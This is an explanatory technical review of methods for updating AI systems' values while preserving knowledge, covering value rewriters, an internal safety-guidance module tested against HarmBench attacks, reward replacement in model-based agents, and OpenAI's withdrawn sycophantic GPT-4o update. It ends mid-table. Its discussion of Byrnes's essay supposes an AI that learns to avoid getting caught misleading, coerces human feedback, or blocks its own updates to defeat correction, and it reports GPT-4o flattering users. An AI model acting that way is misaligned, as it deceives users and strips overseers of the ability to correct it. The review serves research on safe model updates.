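The consistency reward compares the rewrite with the original but doesn't check whether the original is true. If the main model writes that cooked rice keeps for four weeks, a faithful rewriter will preserve the mistake. The reward would also discourage the update in the rice example, because the update deletes a reminder that was in the original. One of Chen and colleagues' rewriting prompts even forbids omitting critical warnings. VISA is therefore better suited to changing how an answer is framed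 than to changing what it includes.

The table gives the main results for a rewriter built on Qwen3-4B, along with larger models that received only prompts. Higher is better in both columns.

| Rewriter | Consistency with original | Similarity to target values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.234 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with VISA | 0.873 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 0.841 | 0.694 |
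| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.783 | 0.709 |
| GPT-4o, prompt asking for reasoning | 0.651 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, short prompt | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.493 | 0.759 |

Training improved consistency far more than it improved value similarity. Several prompted models matched the target values better than VISA did, but they changed more of the content. In one example, GPT-4o added material about collective well-being and sustainable practices when rewriting advice about prioritising tasks. Its consistency score was 0.03, compared with 0.87 for VISA.

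Part of VISA's advantage may come from copying the original text. A rewriter that returned the original unchanged would get an almost perfect consistency score, and its value similarity might also be fairly high, since most updates leave many of the ten values as they were. Chen and colleagues do not report this baseline. The results for their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, give some reason for concern, because training raised its consistency from 0.783 to 0.848 but also slightly increased its distance from the target values, from 1.077 to 1.082. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both measures, with consistency rising from 0.419 to 0.820 and distance falling from 0.816 to 0.742.

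The consistency figure for Qwen3-4B is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of training methods, Chen and colleagues report 0.760 for the trained version and 0.512 for the untrained one. If the lower figure for VISA is more representative, VISA's rewrites were less consistent than those GPT-4o produced with a short prompt.

A rewriter can learn to score well on its detector without expressing the intended values, so it matters who graded the values. Chen and colleagues do not name the model that measured value similarity in the tests, but they call the detector their "fundamental measurement tool", so they probably used it both to train the rewriter and to grade it. Human judgments gave some independent support. VISA had the highest overall win rate in people's pairwise comparisons, 57.0%, ahead of GPT-4o and DeepSeek. When people identified the values in its answers, the average match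 with the target was 7.60 out of 10. These results make it less likely that the rewriter had merely exploited flaws in the detector, but they don't confirm the exact similarity scores.

An update that fits the ten values needs only a new instruction or a new target. A rule outside them, such as "leave out the rice reminder", would need another dimension or a different detector, and the rewriter would have to be retrained. VISA also has to write every answer twice, so the user waits longer or sees the text only after the second model has started. The rewriter still depends on the frozen model's answer. If the frozen model refuses, a rewriter that stays consistent with the refusal can make it warmer but can't supply the missing information.

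Chen and colleagues also used VISA to reduce the value drift that mathematics training causes. They rewrote the training answers to express different values, trained temporary copies of the main model on each version, and shifted the values towards those that best combined accuracy with low drift. Compared with ordinary training, drift was 35% lower in Qwen3-0.6B and 43% lower in Qwen3-8B, and mathematics scores barely changed. The search optimised the same two measures that they reported, so the gains may be smaller on other tests. Because this use of VISA trains the main model, it loses the protection of frozen weights.

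### A guidance module inside the model

*Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen et al., ICML 2026) presents the Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT), which works while the frozen model is writing its answer. SVGT reads the model's internal state partway through the network, checks whether the text is becoming harmful, and adds signals that later layers can use.

An encoder first compresses the internal state into a value space of 128 to 256 numbers. It has two paths, because the same answer can be harmless after one prompt and dangerous after another. One path looks for general signs of harm, and the other interprets the answer in the light of the prompt:

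$$z = \mathcal{R}\left(f_u(h_v) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(f_c(h_v), f_c(h_p))\right)$$

Here h_v is the current state, h_p is the prompt's state, f_u and f_c are the two paths, λ sets the weight of the context, and R is a set of layers that refines the combined result.

A discriminator, which is a single linear layer, then gives z a risk score s. If the score is above zero, the module calculates a correction in the direction that lowers it fastest:

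$$\Delta z = -\eta\,\frac{s}{\|\nabla_z s\|}\,\frac{\nabla_z s}{\|\nabla_z s\|}$$

Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the risk score is 2. With η at its default of 1, the correction is (−0.24, −0.32). Because the discriminator is linear, adding this correction to z would change the score by 3 × (−0.24) + 4 × (−0.32) = −2, bringing it to zero.

The module uses the correction to produce five to ten bridge tokens, which are extra internal states placed between the prompt and the answer. The main model's later layers can attend to these tokens as they would to words, though the tokens don't stand for words. When Chen and colleagues instead added the correction directly to the internal state of Llama-3.2-3B, the model's text became less fluent and its average harm score was higher (13.29 compared with 7.84 on one dataset).

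The module recalculates the bridge tokens every five tokens of output, mixing 80% of the previous set with 20% of the newly calculated one. This keeps the guidance from changing abruptly but also makes it slow to react. After three updates, or 15 tokens, the old signal still makes up 51% of the total. An answer that suddenly turns harmful could therefore continue for a while before the guidance adjusts.

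Chen and colleagues keep the main model frozen and train the other parts in three stages. They first train the discriminator and the general path on separate pieces of text, then add the path that uses context, and finally train the part that makes bridge tokens. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Main model | No guidance | Safety instruction in the prompt | DPO with adapters | SVGT |
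|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 70.3 | 41.2 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.0 | 37.0 | 25.5 | 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.2 | 38.8 | 35.5 | 17.2 |

A separate classifier graded these attacks, which makes the results more reliable than the harm scores from SVGT's own discriminator, because the module was trained to lower those scores. Chen and colleagues also compared four outside judges on a sample of 100 attacks. Their estimates of the success rate ranged from 63% to 67% without SVGT and from 19% to 21% with it, which rules out the possibility that the module had only learned to fool its own discriminator.

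However, an attack can fail without the model giving a sensible refusal. Chen and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". When they asked GPT-2 with SVGT how to destroy a historical artifact, its answer began "I cannot recommend it enough" and went on to discuss resources for preserving artifacts. This counted as a refusal. The module had steered the model away from the harmful request, but GPT-2's ability still limited how coherent the answer could be.

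Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly even though the weights were frozen. With SVGT, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 55% to 53% on 1,000 MMLU questions and from 64% to 61% on 500 school mathematics problems. Its refusals of safe but sensitive questions rose from 14.8% to 16.4%, or four more out of 250. Chance could explain some of these small differences. SVGT also raised the model's average perplexity on ordinary text and safe answers from 6.71 to 7.34, while DPO raised it to 9.21. The developer can undo SVGT's effects by switching the module off, and DPO's by removing the adapters.

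SVGT needed only 3% more memory, but it made generation 52% to 65% slower, which is harder to ignore. Chen and colleagues suggest activating the module only when the risk changes sharply, but they have not tested this.

Interference can also occur within the module's own weights. Adding the context path greatly improved the discriminator on BeaverTails, a dataset where harm often depends on the prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, the chance that it scored a random harmful answer as riskier than a random safe one rose from 78.5% to 90.9%. On WildGuardMix, where harm is usually more obvious, the figure fell slightly for Llama, from 94.4% to 93.9%, and more for Mistral, from 94.1% to 90.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to gradients from the new path disturbing the refinement layers that both paths share. A separate value component protects the main model from forgetting, but a developer still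 has to check that updating the component has not damaged its older judgements.

To add a new rule, a developer would need new labelled examples and would probably have to retrain the discriminator and the bridge-token generator. Chen and colleagues used about 30,000 examples from each of two main datasets for each later stage. They point out that developers could swap modules for different cultures or users, but their experiments tested only safety, using one module at a time. The rice reminder would be a harder test than most safety rules because the module would have to discourage a warning in one context while allowing similar ones in others.

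The frozen model also limits what the module can detect. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations unlike the training data, the discriminator's score for ranking harmful text above safe text fell from 96.3% to 79.4%. The score of a linear layer that reads the frozen state directly, much like a simple reward head, fell from 88.0% to 55.4%, close to chance. The encoder evidently made better use of the state, but it had no other source of information. Chen and colleagues estimate that the discriminator still fails in about 10% of cases, especially when role-play or several steps of reasoning obscure a request's purpose.

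## Agents with a separate world model and reward function

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent's knowledge is in a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and its values are in a separate reward function, which scores the predicted outcomes. A developer can in principle replace the reward function and keep the world model, but most agents also store the results of earlier planning, which depend on both.

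### Replacing only the scorer

A planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(\hat{s}_{t+1})$$

Here ŝ is a state predicted by the world model, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A planner that searches every plan to its end can use a new r immediately.

Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 4 at one exit after three steps, or a reward of 2 at another after four. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first exit has a discounted value of 2.92 and the second 1.31. If the developer cuts the first reward to 1, that exit's value falls to 0.73 and the planner switches to the second.

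Searching that far is slow, so most agents cache their results. A value function stores the future reward expected from each state, and a policy stores the action to take there. Planning then needs only a short look ahead:

$$V_{new}(s) = \max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat{p}}\left[\gamma V_{old}(s') + \hat{r}(s,a)\right]$$

where s′ is the next state and the terms with hats come from the learned model. After the reward changes, V still holds 2.92 at the robot's position, and the policy still points to the first exit. Both are wrong until updates have spread back from the exit to the robot.

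Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, tested agents on this kind of change, using the same rewards. After the reward at the first exit fell from 4 to 1, the agents trained only in a small zone around that exit, but the tests started them anywhere. Three simple model-based agents had learned the original task equally well, but only one adapted. It updated the values of states chosen at random from the whole environment. Another updated only the value of the state it was in, so its values outside the zone stayed out of date. The third had a model that predicted two steps ahead under its own behaviour, so its predictions outside the zone still assumed the old policy. The two that failed to adapt mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. They scored below an agent with no world model, which kept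 going to the first exit and collecting 1.

Larger agents had similar trouble. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) found that MuZero, which had set records on Atari games, fell well short of ideal adaptation on the simple task of driving a car up a hill. Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images, also failed to adapt. Both agents learn the reward from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. When the buffer kept its old data, the agents kept overestimating the reward that had fallen. When the researchers cleared it, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

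*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems by changing what the buffer discards. Each new experience replaces the oldest one from nearby states, so outdated rewards disappear while experience from elsewhere remains. A separate network, trained on early random exploration, identifies which states are close together. The method substantially improved adaptation in PlaNet and DreamerV2, but in a complex environment, random exploration may cover too little to train this network well.

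These agents had to discover the new reward. A developer who supplies a complete new reward function can recompute the reward for every stored experience, which replaces the outdated labels without deleting any experiences. The agent still has to relearn its value function and policy, but it can do much of that inside its world model, without acting in the real environment.

### Successor features

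Part of this relearning is avoidable if the agent stores more than a single total. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features:

$$r_t = \phi_t \cdot w$$

The features φ describe what happened, such as parcels delivered and energy used, and the weights w say how much each one matters. Since w is the same at every step, it can come out of the sum:

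$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\phi_{t+1}\cdot w\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\phi_{t+1}\right]\cdot w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Q is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. The vector ψ contains the expected total of each feature, and these totals are the successor features. The agent learns them as it would learn an ordinary value function, treating each feature in turn as the reward.

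Suppose a delivery robot has learned two plans. Ignoring the discount, their totals and scores are:

| Plan | Parcels | Energy | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the reward counts only parcels, the robot chooses plan A. If it also subtracts half a point per unit of energy, the robot chooses plan B, with no new learning. The choice changes once the penalty exceeds a quarter of a point per unit. A developer who doesn't know the weights w can estimate them from examples of the new rewards by ordinary regression.

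Re-scoring finds the best stored plan, which may not be the best possible one. A route that delivered three parcels for one unit of energy would score 2.5 under the new weights, but the robot can't choose it if it never learned it. Barreto and colleagues get more out of the stored policies by letting the agent choose again at every step:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\, \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

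The robot could follow plan A for part of its round and plan B for the rest. If the stored totals are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy. Its shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{max}\,\min_j\|w - w_j\| + \epsilon\right)$$

where w_j are the weights for which the agent has already learned optimal policies, φ_max is the largest size of the features in one step, and ε is the error in the stored scores. The guarantee weakens as the new preferences move away from the old ones. In the parcel example the weights moved by 0.5. With γ at 0.9, φ_max at 1 and no error, the limit is 10 points, far more than the difference between the two plans. The formula is more useful for deciding which policies to store than for predicting the result of a particular update.

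Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated house of four rooms, where the values of three kinds of object changed 250 times. The agent earned more than twice the average reward of one that reused old policies without successor features. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8. But the designers had chosen the arm's distances to all 12 targets as its features, so the features already included information about the other 8.

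Changing the weights w can't express a preference about noise if noise isn't one of the features. If two routes both deliver three parcels for two units of energy, and one passes a hospital at night, every choice of w gives them the same score. The developer has to add noise as a feature and learn its total for each stored policy, though the totals for parcels and energy remain valid. Some rules don't fit even when all the features are present. "Deliver at least three parcels, then save energy" depends on a running count, so a weighted sum of each step's parcels and energy can't express it unless the agent also tracks the count.

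### Forward-backward representations

Choosing the features by hand requires guessing what future rewards will concern. Forward-backward (FB) representations learn a summary of where each policy leads, which should serve many rewards. The summary has two parts:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s'|s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

M measures how often the agent will later visit state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π_z, with later visits counting for less. F and B are learned lists of numbers, ρ is how common each state is in the training data, and z is a code that selects a policy. Multiplying the visits by the reward in each state and adding them up gives

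$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\left[r(s')\,B(s')\right]$$

To introduce a new reward, the developer scores a sample of stored states, multiplies each state's B vector by its score, averages the results, and gives that average to the policy as its code, without changing any network weights. If three stored states have B vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their scores are 1, 0 and −0.5, the code is about (0.17, −0.17). Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning, and *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) reported that FB and one form of successor features performed nearly as well as agents trained directly on each reward.

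The agent trains with sampled codes, each of which stands for some reward, so its training is not entirely free of values. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method "pseudo reward-free".

The code is also limited in what it can represent. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. A robot with 1,000 possible positions and ten actions would need 10,000 dimensions, and one with continuous movement would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. This is the noise problem again, but harder to see because nobody has a list of what the compressed features leave out.

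The same paper found that training may not converge. F describes where a policy leads, but the agent chooses its policy using F, so each changes the other. On a toy problem with three states, FB had noticeable errors even after 100,000 training steps. Zheng and colleagues' alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B for the fixed policy that produced the training data, then improves on that policy once for each reward. Its errors on the toy problem fell to one ten-millionth or less within 40,000 steps.

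### Results with rewards given after training

Zheng and colleagues then compared the methods on ten simulated domains, each with four or five tasks whose rewards were provided only after training. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
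| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

One-step FB scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average, although much of that average comes from the four-legged robot, and the median is nearer 1.3. It did badly at moving a cube from non-image data. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a reward given only at one goal state reduces the code to that state's B vector, while the methods that did better explicitly learn distances to goals. No method did best on every task, so a developer can't yet choose one and expect it to handle any reward.

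*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied FB to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot could pursue a new reward, reach a pose or follow a recorded movement without retraining. In simulation, an idealised version with full information about the robot's state earned an average reward of 299.3 per 500-step episode. The deployable version, which had only the robot's sensor history and was trained with varied physics and disturbances, earned 221.9, about 26% less. In a different simulator, the deployable version earned 207.3.

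Some of the robot's values are part of the policy before anyone supplies a reward. Training maximises

$$F^{\top}z + \lambda_D Q_D + \lambda_R Q_R$$

where Q_D favours movement that resembles recordings of people and Q_R penalises unsafe or physically damaging behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit. A new code changes only z. A developer who later wanted the robot to move in an unhumanlike way, or who needed a stricter joint limit, might have to retrain the policy. For a safety limit this is partly an advantage, because a careless new reward doesn't remove the training that discouraged unsafe movement. Li and colleagues can also search for a better z when the first one works poorly, which takes a few episodes of practice and leaves the networks unchanged.

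### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Two researchers have proposed a similar separation for much more general systems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, including a perception module that estimates the state of the world, a world model that predicts what could happen next, and an actor that searches for actions with a low predicted cost. A short-term memory records states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the current task.

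The sixth module computes the cost, which works like a negative reward. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. The other part is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the actor can avoid costs that would arise after its plan ends.

LeCun's paper specifies that neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost, so that the agent's behaviour does not collapse or drift. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, quotes this passage in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* and argues that nobody yet knows how to write a suitable intrinsic cost. If he is right, developers will need to correct the intrinsic cost after release, which the design forbids. They can put temporary preferences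 into the configurator or the trainable costs, but they would have to replace the intrinsic cost to fix a mistake in it.

After such a replacement, the world model could stay, but the critic would still predict the old cost and the memory would still contain old costs. Slides by LeCun (2022) describe another cache, a fast policy that the agent trains on the results of slow planning so that it can later act without searching. That policy would also need retraining.

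The agent's values can also change when the cost module is frozen, because the cost depends on a state produced by learned perception. If perception keeps learning, the cost can shift, as a frozen reward head's scores do when its backbone changes. Meta AI lists how to train the critic and the configurator among the unsolved parts of the design, so researchers cannot yet test the whole system to measure how serious this would be.

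### Byrnes on when to stop updating desires

Byrnes divides the brain into a steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies innate reward signals such as pain, and a learning subsystem, which acquires knowledge and desires during life. He expects a future brain-like AI to have similar parts, with programmers writing the reward function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes two learning processes. One updates the world model without changing desires, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other changes desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it, and wants to do it again.

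The second process resembles temporal-difference learning, which corrects a stored value using the reward that follows:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

If V is 2, α is 0.1 and the outcome is worth nothing, V falls to 1.8. Replacing the reward function therefore changes desires only gradually, as new experience corrects them. Setting α to zero stops desires from changing while the world model continues to learn.

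Byrnes's essay is about when to stop updating an AI's desires. If the updates continue, the desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. An AI that earns reward from human feedback could come to want the feedback itself, and force people to give it. Stopping the updates at a set time is too crude, because the AI may learn an unintended desire before the one the programmers intended. Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because the former is tied more directly to people's reactions.

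He therefore considers blocking only some updates. Programmers could attach a strong desire to a concept already in the world model, such as human flourishing, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. Human compassion may also involve selective updates. In his account, people learn to recognise others' feelings when others are physically present and don't unlearn this when they are alone. An AI might also block updates itself, as a person avoids cigarettes so as not to start wanting them. This would protect good desires, but an agent that foresaw the effect of a new reward could also defeat a developer's correction by avoiding the situations where it would learn from that reward.

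Stopping updates has its own dangers, because the remaining desires depend on the order of the agent's experiences and are tied to concepts that keep changing as the world model learns. An AI that wants "human flourishing" may encounter a new technology that fits some meanings of the phrase and violates others. A person would consult their own moral reactions, which Byrnes thinks the AI would lack. One reader replied that much of human morality comes from culture, which a world model can learn, and that current language models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases. Byrnes answers a similar objection in a footnote, arguing that language models were trained on a great deal of science fiction, so strange scenarios are often less new to them than they seem.

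Byrnes offers no solution, and the system he describes does not exist. He concedes that freezing desires may reduce the AI's abilities somewhat, depending on how much it relies on learned habits rather than planning. If the AI needs some updates to stay capable, he thinks programmers could probably keep the resulting desires too weak to override the intended ones.

### Gaps left by the old values

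Even when the world model is well separated from the reward function, the old reward has influenced which data the model learned from. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that late in training, most of an agent's experience comes from states along the best path for the current reward, and its predictions about other states get worse. For example, a robot trained to deliver as many parcels as possible has driven mostly on fast roads. If the reward changes to include energy use, the best route may use slow roads, for which the model has little data. The planner may then choose a slow road because the model wrongly predicts that it will take little energy.

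A broader training set reduces this risk but needs good exploration, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among the assumptions behind zero-shot methods. For example, the simulated humanoid in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), on which BFM-Zero builds, struggled with movements far from its motion-capture data, such as those on the ground.

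The world model may also lack the information required to apply a new value. That simulated humanoid senses only its own body, so it can't follow a preference about objects around it. LeCun's design leaves out some information deliberately. The perception module extracts what matters for the task, and the encoder may drop details that are hard to predict. In Meta AI's example, a driver needs to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on the trees. If the developer later wants the vehicle to avoid damaging roadside plants, the cost module may receive no usable information about them. The developer then has to collect new observations and retrain perception and the world model, which puts the existing knowledge at risk again.

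## Testing an update and recovering what it lost

A developer who retrains any part of a system can find out what the update damaged only by comparing the new version with a record of what the old one could do. They have to make that record before training starts.

### What to keep and what to change

The record begins with a retention set, a fixed set of tests for what the update must not damage. It should cover at least five things:

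| What should stay | How to test it | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Short questions with one right answer, including some from the subject of the update | Right answers turn wrong |
| Skills | Mathematics, code, translation and instructions that a program can check | Lower scores |
| Calibration | The same factual questions, with the model's confidence in each answer | A wider gap between confidence and accuracy |
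| Text prediction | Fixed samples of ordinary text | Higher perplexity |
| Preferences | Pairs in which the same answer should still win | The other answer wins |

The preferences that should change belong on a separate list. For the rice reminder, that list would hold unseen cooking pairs in which the plain answer should now score higher. The retention set would hold neighbouring cases in which nothing should change, such as a warning about medicine doses or a question about how to reheat rice.

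Kim and colleagues keep the two kinds of result apart in the same way, with one formula for forgetting and another for the gain in alignment:

$$F = C(\pi_{ref}) - C(\pi_{\theta}), \qquad R = A(\pi_{\theta}) - A(\pi_{ref})$$

Training Llama on all the harmlessness pairs lowered C, its average accuracy on tests of general ability, by 5.42 points (F). It raised A, its accuracy on unseen preference pairs, by 8.67 points (R). The paper's selection method aims for the largest R − F, which is 3.25 points here. A developer who looked only at that figure would see an improvement and miss the loss in general ability.

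Published test suites rarely cover all five rows of the table. Sun and colleagues used ten tests, which cover safety, facts, instruction-following and resistance to misleading wording, but not calibration or text prediction.

The developer should run the old model on every test before the update and save each answer as well as the totals. Running it twice is better, because a model that samples its words will change some answers even without an update. Questions from the retention set should not be used in the replay data or to compute any gradients the training protects. Otherwise the tests will overstate how much the model retained.

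### Comparing answer by answer

Suppose the retention set has 1,000 factual questions. After the update, 40 right answers become wrong and 25 wrong answers become right. Accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points, although 65 answers have changed.

If the update had no overall effect on accuracy, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results of this kind, measures how uneven the split is:

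$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-25)^2}{40+25} = 3.46$$

where b is the number of answers that turned wrong and c the number that turned right. The statistic has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result does not establish a loss. With the same rates on 4,000 questions, 160 answers turn wrong and 100 turn right. The statistic is then 13.8, which does establish one.

The smaller test doesn't show that the update was harmless, either. Its 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 points, so the true loss could be twice the measured one. With 4,000 questions, the interval is about 0.7 to 2.3 points. A developer who can accept a loss of one point should say so in advance and require the whole interval to lie below one point, a requirement that neither result meets.

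Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real damage, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The remedy is to repeat any failed test with fresh questions.

It also helps to read the 40 lost answers. If they come from every subject, the training probably disturbed the whole network, and a lower learning rate may be enough. If 30 of them concern food safety, the new cooking pairs are the likely cause.

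### Telling lost knowledge from knowledge out of reach

Some of the 40 answers may still be in the network, as the experiments on spurious forgetting showed. The easiest check is to ask the questions again in another form, for instance with a few worked examples in the prompt. If that fails, the developer can briefly retrain a copy of the model on other questions of the same kind and then ask the original 40 again, which must stay out of the retraining data.

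Both checks need a control group because the model will get some answers right by luck. On questions with four options, guessing alone would get about 10 of the 40 right. The developer can give the same treatment to 40 questions that both the old and updated models got wrong. Suppose 30 of the lost answers return and the model gets 9 of the control questions right. If guesses are right equally often in both groups, the model had retained about 27 of the 40 lost answers.

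The equivalent check for a reward model is to freeze the updated backbone and train a new head on other facts. If the new head ranks "four days" above "four weeks", the backbone still represents the difference and only the old head has stopped using it. In every version of this test, a success is stronger evidence that the knowledge remains than a failure is that it is gone.

A little training can bring back knowledge that is merely inaccessible, but the developer has to restore erased knowledge from old weights or old data.

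### Why the reward model's accuracy is not enough

An updated reward model can pass every test on preference pairs and still train a policy poorly. The altered-caption experiments showed that two heads can get the same score on a benchmark but differ in what they reward. Li and colleagues also trained a head to distinguish each image's caption from those of other images. This head reached 99% accuracy in training but scored below the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench because it had learned a shortcut based on length and style.

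They then used the heads to pick the best of 16 answers, which is closer to how reward models are used. Earlier work they cite found that, for judges that write out their verdicts, benchmark accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with success at this kind of selection. But the benchmark ranking of Li's heads did not predict their ranking in use. The head that most reduced invented objects in captions scored lower than its predecessor on every reward benchmark.

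One reason for the mismatch is that an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. A reward model might rank 99 pairs in 100 correctly but give far too high a score to one rare kind of bad answer, which the policy will then learn to produce.

A trial before policy training can catch some of these errors. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and the old and new reward models score them. For each prompt, people compare the old model's highest-scoring answer with the new model's, without knowing which is which. This trial can't reveal flaws in answers that the current policy never writes, so the developer has to test the trained policy against the retention set and the list of intended changes again.

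### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model's answers more flattering, had passed most of the company's tests. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another was an added reward signal based on users' ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers.

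OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. Automated tests, especially those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. The company decided to launch the model because of the users' response.

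The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to the reward. A policy trained to earn approval should do well on a measure of approval whether or not its answers have improved. A retention set could have caught the problem if it included pairs in which the better answer disagrees with a user who is wrong.

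The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

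OpenAI then announced changes to its release process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the checks before deployment.
- Some updates will first go to users who volunteer to try them.
- Spot checks by people will count for more in the final decision.
- Release notes will describe known limitations, even for updates that OpenAI expects to be subtle.

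### Rolling back

Restoring the previous version repairs all the damage, but it also removes all the new values and everything else in the release. For GPT-4o, the other changes included work on memory and fresher data. Changing GPT-4o's system prompt was faster but only a partial fix, because it left the weights unchanged.

After a rollback, the developer still has to find which change was at fault. Removing the changes one at a time may not be enough if each looked harmless alone. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, and each combination needs its own training run and tests. A developer who releases a new reward separately from other changes has far fewer combinations to test and loses less by rolling back.

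### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer who wants to keep part of the update can average the policy's weights from before and after it:

$$\theta_{avg} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{old} + \alpha\,\theta_{new}$$

Averaging the weights from before and after the update takes no training. In the two-weight model, averaging (1, 1) and (3, 1) gives (2, 1), which undoes half the damage but also half the update. The old answer is now one too high, and the new one is one short of its target.

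The trade-off can be better in a deep network. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, using a language model with three billion parameters. As preference training raised the reward, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense scores first rose and then fell. They compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight movement, low-rank adapters and other remedies. All the methods reduced the alignment tax and lowered the reward, but averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It beat replay on two of three groups of tests, even when the replay data was four times as large as the preference data. Lin and colleagues point out that even this amount of replay data covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

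They also found that the best ratio differs between layers. Averaging the lower layers improved both the reward and the scores on the general tests, perhaps because both rely on the same basic features of words. Using a separate ratio for each group of layers improved the trade-off further.

Later results give a better idea of the drawbacks of averaging. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* blends pretrained models with their finished assistant versions. The table gives its results for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro is a set of hard exam questions. ToxiGen is a test of toxicity, and higher scores mean safer behavior.

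| Share of assistant weights | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
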